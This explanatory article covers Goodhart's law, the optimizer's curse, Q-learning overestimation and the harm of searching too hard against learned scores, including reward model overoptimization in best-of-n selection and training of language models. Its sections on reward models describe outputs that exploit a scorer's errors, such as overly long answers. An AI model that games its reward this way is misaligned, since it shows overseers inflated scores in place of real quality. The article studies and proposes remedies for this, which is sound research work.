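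Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They considered someone who picks at random among the options with a score of at least t. As t rises, the average true value of the chosen option returns to the average for all options:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid X+V\ge t]=E[V].$$

The theorem requires the true value V and the error X to be independent, and V to have a finite average. The error must be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Extreme true values must also be enough rarer than extreme errors that, for some p > 1, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

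The last condition matters because heavy-tailed errors do no harm if true values have heavy tails too. If V and X are independent and have the same distribution, the average true value at any given score is half that score, however heavy the tails are.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that raising the threshold can instead increase the average true value without limit. This happens when the errors have very light tails, as normal noise does, and are independent of the true values, and when there is no upper limit on how good an option can be.

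Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with training language models to score highly on a learned measure of human preferences. Developers commonly penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the *KL divergence* between its new and original output distributions. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty cannot rule out failure when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, because there are always models that have an arbitrarily high average score and stay arbitrarily close to the original but are no more useful.

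For example, suppose an error above x has probability x⁻³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A model that produces them 1% of the time gains about 15 points in average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A model that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs gains the same 15 points at a divergence of only 0.0003. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. The learned scores the researchers tested also appeared to be light-tailed.

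Even when errors have light tails, selecting for higher scores can make the choice worse if the errors depend on the true values. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, true values are standard normal. The score is exact for options worth more than 1 or less than −1, but for the ordinary options in between it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Every score is unbiased, yet raising the selection threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average true value of the selected options from 0.74 to 0.34. Only about one option in 740 is worth more than 3, while one in 20 is an ordinary option that scores above 3 by luck.

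As the threshold keeps rising, the average tends to 1, because very high thresholds favour the best of the ordinary options. Kwa and colleagues say it tends to zero, but their conclusion still holds, since the average stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent.

### Scores that fail in unusual cases

"Goodhart" in these results refers to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the form depends on the tail of the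 gap's distribution, where the gap is the difference between the measure and the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures by cause:

- *Regressional:* choosing a high score also selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse.
- *Extremal:* selection leads to unusual cases, where the score no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary ones.
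- *Causal:* an action changes the score without changing the goal in the same way. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure of learning but not the learning.
- *Adversarial:* someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both can be true because a Bayesian correction can make the estimate of the winner's value right on average but cannot recover the information lost to noise. The winner may therefore still not be the best option.

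Extremal failures are harder to correct because data from ordinary cases may show no sign of them. Suppose an option of size x has a true value of x − x²/10. Someone who has seen only options with x below 1 might use x as the score, which is wrong by less than 0.1 for all of them. True value peaks at 2.5 when x is 5 and falls below zero when x exceeds 10. Choosing the highest score means choosing the largest available x, so widening the range of options eventually makes the choice harmful, even though the score contains no random noise.

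Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal failure *model insufficiency*, because the score is too simple a model of the goal. They distinguish it from a *change in regime*, in which the relationship between the score and the goal is different in extreme cases. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for.

### The same bias in Q-learning

The optimizer's curse becomes more serious when each inflated estimate feeds into the next. This happens in *Q-learning*, a method by which a program learns from experience how much future reward to expect from each action. The estimate for action a in situation s is Q(s, a). After taking the action, receiving a reward r and reaching a new situation s′, the program moves this estimate towards

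$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum tends to pick an action that the program has overestimated, and the update passes the overestimate back to the previous situation.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this effect. If n actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high on average by

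$$c=\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, the overestimate c is 0.2. Suppose the last action before the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The action before it should be worth 0.9, but the program estimates 0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.08. One step earlier, the estimate is 0.9 × (1.08 + 0.2) ≈ 1.15 instead of 0.81. The program therefore rates actions higher the further they are from the goal. Thrun and Schwartz showed that if the overestimate is this large at every step, learning should fail whenever γ is above 1/(1 + c), which is 0.83 here. In their simulation of a robot steering around an obstacle, even the most successful learning method failed completely once γ reached 0.98.

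In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy that separates choosing an action from evaluating it. The program keeps two sets of estimates based on different experiences, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the earlier example with ten options, a second, independent score for the winner would average 1.09, its true value, instead of 2.18. This is still below 1.54, the average value of the best option, because the first score sometimes picks the wrong one. Van Hasselt proved that an estimate made this way is never too high on average but can be too low.

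Van Hasselt tested both methods on roulette, with 170 ways to bet a dollar and the option of walking away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with one common setting gave estimates above $22 for every bet, while the double method's estimates were much closer to the true values.

Overestimates can make the choice worse when they differ between actions, but not when they are equal, as in the rook endgame. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found that in some Atari games the program's scores fell when the overestimation began. A version of the double method made the estimates more accurate and raised the scores, although its two sets of estimates were not fully separate because one was an older copy of the other. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025)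 trained two sets on different samples of experience, which further reduced overestimation and gave better results in 47 of 57 games.

### How minimaxing differs

Several works connect these problems. Van Hasselt cites Smith and Winkler's paper when discussing the bias in Q-learning, and Nagarajan and colleagues call that bias the optimizer's curse. *Learning to Play* attributes game-tree pathology to repeated maximum operations, which amplify the noise in an evaluation function's estimates. Pearl's objection that minimaxing treats estimates as exact also applies to Q-learning and to anyone who takes the highest score at face value. This extension of his objection is an inference, as are the comparisons that follow.

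Minimax alternates maximums, which push errors upward, with minimums, which push them downward. Suppose every leaf is worth zero, each score has independent standard normal noise, and there are two moves per position. The maximum of two scores averages 0.56. If every level takes a maximum, the average rises to 1.03 after two levels and about 3.2 after ten. If the second level takes a minimum instead, the average falls to 0.10. As maximums and minimums continue to alternate, the average settles near 0.30.

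The scores also become more alike at each level, until nearly all of them are close to 0.30. This loss of variety makes the choices worse in Nau's trees. In the example with scores from 0 to 3, the winning move's average score falls from 2 at depth 1 to 1 at depth 14, where it ties with the losing move. By contrast, someone choosing among 100 options with normally distributed noise makes a good choice, but its score is badly inflated.

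Correcting for inflated scores would therefore not fix Nau's kind of pathology, because subtracting the same amount from two equal scores leaves them equal. A second evaluation of the leaves would help only if the program used it before minimaxing merged the values.

The number of good moves also affects the two problems differently. Thrun and Schwartz expected little overestimation in games, because a position often has few good moves and the best one stands out. Nau found pathology mainly where winning moves were scarce. These views are compatible because Thrun and Schwartz were considering errors too small to make a bad move look best, whereas in Nau's model a losing move can receive any score that a winning move can.

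Searches without an opponent are closer to the optimizer's curse. A path-finding agent takes the lowest estimated cost at every level, so no opposing step offsets the bias toward underestimates. However, other causes explained most of the pathology on game maps.

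## What happens when AI systems search against learned scores?

Many AI systems search for the output that another model scores highest. The scoring model learns from examples, such as answers that people preferred. Nobody knows in advance where it will go wrong, so researchers have to test whether searching harder helps. The systems in this section face no opponent, but in some cases searching more still leads to worse choices.

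### Oversearching in rules and decision trees

The oldest results concern programs that learn to classify cases, such as loan applications, from past examples. A rule learner tries out rules, such as "refuse if the balance is below 10,000", and scores each one by how well it fits the examples. A *greedy* learner improves a rule one step at a time, while a wider search compares many more candidates. In *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) found that wider searches produced less accurate classifiers in many of the real-world domains they tested.

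One likely reason is that some rules fit by luck. A worthless rule that applies to five training examples, and has a 1/2 chance of getting each one right, has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If such rules are independent, a search through ten of them has a 27% chance of finding at least one that looks perfect, and a search through 100 has a 96% chance. This is the optimizer's curse with unequal noise, because a rule that applies to five examples has a much less reliable score than one that applies to 500.

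Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed a *layered* search, which starts greedily and widens in stages until it meets a stopping criterion. It was often more accurate than either a greedy search or a moderately wide one.

Murthy and Salzberg (1995), in *Lookahead and Pathology in Decision Tree Induction*, reported a similar effect for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about it. The standard greedy method picks the best question at each point without considering later questions. Over a very large number of trees, it was as accurate as a method that looked ahead and needed much more computation. Looking ahead sometimes produced trees that were both larger and less accurate. Murthy and Salzberg called this pathology, but it is more like lucky rules than Nau's result, since no opponent chooses any of the branches.

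Luck explains only part of the effect. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) found that it also depends on how the learner scores its rules. More search helped when the score was precision (the share of covered cases that a rule gets right), even though precision easily overrates rules that do well by luck. More search hurt when the score was more complex. Scores that worked well in a greedy search usually gained nothing from a wider one, so Janssen and Fürnkranz suggested using one score to guide the search and another to judge the finished rule.

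In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) says greedy methods are still the most widely used way to learn decision trees, but blames them for poor tree structures. Marton instead adjusts all the questions in a tree together.

### Empty translations and worse Atari play

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and a program searches for the most probable one. Programs usually do this with *beam search*, which keeps only a few partial translations at each step. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used an exact search instead. For more than half of the sentences in an English–German test, the most probable translation was empty.

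Long translations are at a disadvantage because the model multiplies the probabilities of their words. If each of ten words has a probability of 50%, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.1%. An empty translation scores higher if the model assigns even a 0.2% probability to stopping immediately. Beam search produces usable translations partly because it fails to find the highest-scoring output. Random overestimation can't explain why empty translations outscore usable ones, because the scores systematically favour short outputs.

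Tree search in Atari games has produced a result that looks more like game-tree pathology. In 2021, Gal Dalal and colleagues added tree search to agents that had already learned to estimate the future rewards of their actions. The search simulated the result of each action exactly and used the agent's estimates only at the end of each line, but the agents often scored lower than they did without searching. The search reached situations that the agents had rarely met in training, where their estimates were very inaccurate, and it favoured the highest of those estimates. When Dalal and colleagues subtracted a penalty for lines of play that the agent had seldom sampled, searching improved the scores, often more than doubling them. The agents had therefore scored lower because the search took the maximum of estimates that were not equally reliable, as in the last section's example, where 1% of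 the scores were unreliable.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of the chosen answer changes with n. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then selected answers with a small model and treated the large model's scores as the answers' true quality.

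Quality rose at first as n increased, then fell. The fitted curve uses the KL divergence K between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones:

$$K=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},\qquad d=\sqrt K,\qquad R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here R is the gain in true quality, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

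The following table applies the formula to a hypothetical reward model that works best with 100 answers.

| Answers, n | KL divergence, K | Gain in true quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |

Quality declines slowly because d grows very slowly with n. In this example, losing the whole gain would take about 5 million answers.

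Ordinary overestimation cannot cause the decline, because the winner's true value keeps rising with n when the noise is independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call an extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly.

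Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. They compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

The researchers also trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers, instead of selecting among finished ones. Quality again rose and then fell, following d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline with these methods and may have made it worse, so length cannot be the only weakness that training exploits.

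These experiments measure only how far a small reward model departs from a large one. If people sometimes prefer answers that merely look good, a reward model trained on their choices has a further error that this design cannot detect.

### How much the training data matters

Gao and colleagues found that more training data made reward models more robust, but could not describe the relationship with a simple formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed such a formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each smaller model to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average quality it reached as the number of answers varied.

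This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived the relationship from a model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average gain from selection, Δ, satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are candidates for a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest, so the gain cannot exceed what one would get by picking the best of those 2M. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit on Δ by only 37%.

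The experiment does not settle the exact formula. When the smallest reward model was trained on labels without noise, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and the logarithm explained 99.0%. When it was trained on noisy labels, the logarithm fitted slightly better. The diminishing returns are clear, because both formulas fitted far better than growth in proportion to M, which explained 57% of the variation without noise.

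The theorem explains why improvement stops, but not why quality falls. In the proof, the scorer gives each answer its expected quality given the comparisons, so choosing the highest-scoring answer can never lower expected quality, however many answers the program considers. Scoring answers this way is the Bayesian correction from the last section, and a reward model that generalizes badly to unusual answers does not provide it.

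### Better scorers and thousands of answers

More search can still be worthwhile when n is very large. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n selection on GSM8K, a set of elementary school mathematics problems; MATH, a set of harder ones; and the mathematics and chemistry parts of the test collection MMLU. They could check the final answers, so they measured real accuracy instead of relying on a larger reward model. The table shows how accuracy changed when they selected from 8,192 answers by the small language model Phi-3-Mini instead of taking a single answer.

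| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Only the loss on GSM8K is clearly larger than the margin of error. On that test, Huang and colleagues found that as n increased, accuracy with OASST typically rose and then fell, while the reward-model score stayed high. With the two largest reward models, selecting from thousands of answers was much better than not selecting, although selecting from fewer might have been better still. Reward-model size alone does not determine the result, since LLAMA-RM beat the larger ARMO-RM on two of the three tests.

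Their analysis explains why the best n depends on the scorer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that the expected shortfall from an ideal choice is at most about

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n ,$$

where R_max is the highest possible reward, ε is the scorer's typical error on the language model's ordinary answers, and C is large when the model rarely produces good answers. The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because it is also more likely to contain a bad answer with a badly inflated score. The best n grows in proportion to ε^(−2/3), so a scorer with one eighth of the error can support four times as many answers. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss really does grow with √n, so the second term is more than a weakness of the proof.

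### Scoring every step of a solution

Best-of-n selection scores only finished answers, whereas *verifier-guided search* also scores partial solutions to decide which to continue. Yu, Li and Wang tested this kind of search in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), using two language models of 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. At each step, the search generated eight times as many candidates as it would keep, and a learned *verifier* chose among them. One kind of verifier estimated the chance of reaching the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

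Yu and colleagues compared guided search with having the model write the same number of complete solutions independently. They counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was correct. The table shows the advantage of guided search on MATH for one of the language models, with the verifier that estimates the chance of success.

| Difficulty level | 1 complete solution | 32 complete solutions |
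|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6% | −3.1% |
| 2 | +23.0% | −6.0% |
| 3 | +21.3% | −15.6% |
| 4 | +17.7% | −19.3% |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0% | −23.9% |
| 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2% | −32.8% |

Guided search had an advantage in this comparison because it generated about eight times as many steps for each complete solution. It still fell behind, and the gap was largest on the hard problems, where guidance should be most useful.

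Guided search fell behind because the verifier sometimes discarded every partial solution that could have succeeded. This happened in 77% to 89% of the searches that failed with this verifier, depending on the model and the problems. In the rest, the language model had not produced a promising step.

Suppose the verifier leads the program to a correct solution on 75% of problems but discards all the promising steps on the other 25%, while an independent attempt has a 10% chance of success on every problem. With one solution each, guided search solves 75% of problems and independent sampling solves 10%. The chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds rises to 77% with 14 attempts and 97% with 32. Guided search stays at 75% unless keeping more partial solutions lets it solve some of the problems it would otherwise miss.

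This is mostly a case of diminishing returns. Guided search solved more problems as the number of complete solutions increased, but independent attempts improved faster. When Yu and colleagues kept eight partial solutions at each step and generated more candidates to choose from, performance stopped improving and in some cases got worse. Choosing from more candidates also hurts performance when the reward model is weak.

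Of these failures, this one is most like the errors in game trees, because a mistake at any step can ruin the result. If each of ten steps keeps a promising solution 97% of the time, the program still has one at the end only 74% of the time. Lim and Lee studied the same risk in game programs that discard moves without searching them. But the verifier's mistakes do harm by removing options, not by making the scores of the remaining options alike, as minimaxing does.

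### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to stop searching early. This requires knowing where quality peaks, which depends on the scorer and the prompt, so someone has to measure true quality on a sample of answers. The analysis by Aouad and colleagues suggests letting K grow with ln(pM), but p can't be observed directly. Stopping early also gives up any excellent answers a longer search would have found.

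Penalizing KL divergence is another common remedy, but Gao and colleagues found that it affected true quality in the same way as stopping early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the reward-model score without measurably improving the answers. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Huang and colleagues designed a method that limits the influence of any single high score. It gives an answer y with score r(y) the weight

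$$w(y)=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where λ makes the weights average 1 and β sets how cautious the program is. The program then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose that of 1,000 answers, one scores 1.0, another 99 score 0.8 and the remaining 900 score 0.3. Best-of-n selection always returns the answer that scores 1.0, even if that score is a mistake. With β = 0.02, the cautious method returns it 2% of the time and otherwise returns an answer that scores 0.8. Too much caution wastes the information in the scores, since with β = 0.1 the method returns an answer that scores 0.3 about 45% of the time.

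Huang and colleagues proved that, for a suitable β, performance cannot fall below a guaranteed level as n grows. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, the method turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%. With the strongest, the gain was 12.4%, compared with 13.1% for best-of-n selection, a difference within the margin of error. But Huang and colleagues used the best β for each comparison, and in practice the right value depends on errors the user does not know.

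An *ensemble* combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores. If three models each have an independent 5% chance of overrating a particular bad answer, the chance that all three overrate it is 1 in 8,000. If they share the same errors, the chance is still 5%. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. Developers also have to train every model and run each one on every answer.

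Fresh human judgements address the cause more directly, because they show the reward model the unusual answers that the search has started to find. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, the final quality increases by

$$\beta\,d\ln k .$$

Four rounds would therefore add about 1.4βd. They did not test this prediction, and every round requires new labels.

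For step-by-step search, Yu and colleagues tried relying less on the verifier. The program picked partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones. This raised the chance of keeping a promising solution by between 1.6% and 11.8%, with the largest gains on problems unlike those in training. They also tried completing each partial solution once and scoring the result, which helped less and requires finishing every candidate. Both tests measured only the selection of steps, not how many more problems the program would solve.

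### When a program can check the result exactly

Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the solutions was correct, but a user also needs to know which one is correct. In theorem proving, a proof checker such as Lean provides this information by verifying every logical step of a proof written in a formal language and rejecting the proof if any step fails.

If each attempt at a proof succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of having a verified proof after n attempts is

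$$1-(1-p)^n ,$$

which never falls as n increases. With p = 0.1%, it is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000. This resembles a game search that reaches the end of the game.

A learned score can still help such a search decide what to try next. As in the programs that use the product rule to solve games, a wrong score wastes time but cannot make a wrong result pass. But if the program permanently discards options with low scores, it may never find a correct proof that the checker would have accepted.

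The checker also guarantees only the property it checks. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Tests for code usually cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass.

Even rare mistakes by a checker matter when correct attempts are rare too. If a checker accepts every correct attempt and a share f of the wrong ones, the probability that an accepted attempt is correct is

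$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

With p and f both at 1%, about half of the accepted attempts are correct. On a harder problem, with p = 0.1%, only 9% are. Making more attempts raises the chance that the checker will accept something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. A program that keeps trying until every problem has an accepted answer will therefore end up with mostly wrong answers to the hardest ones.
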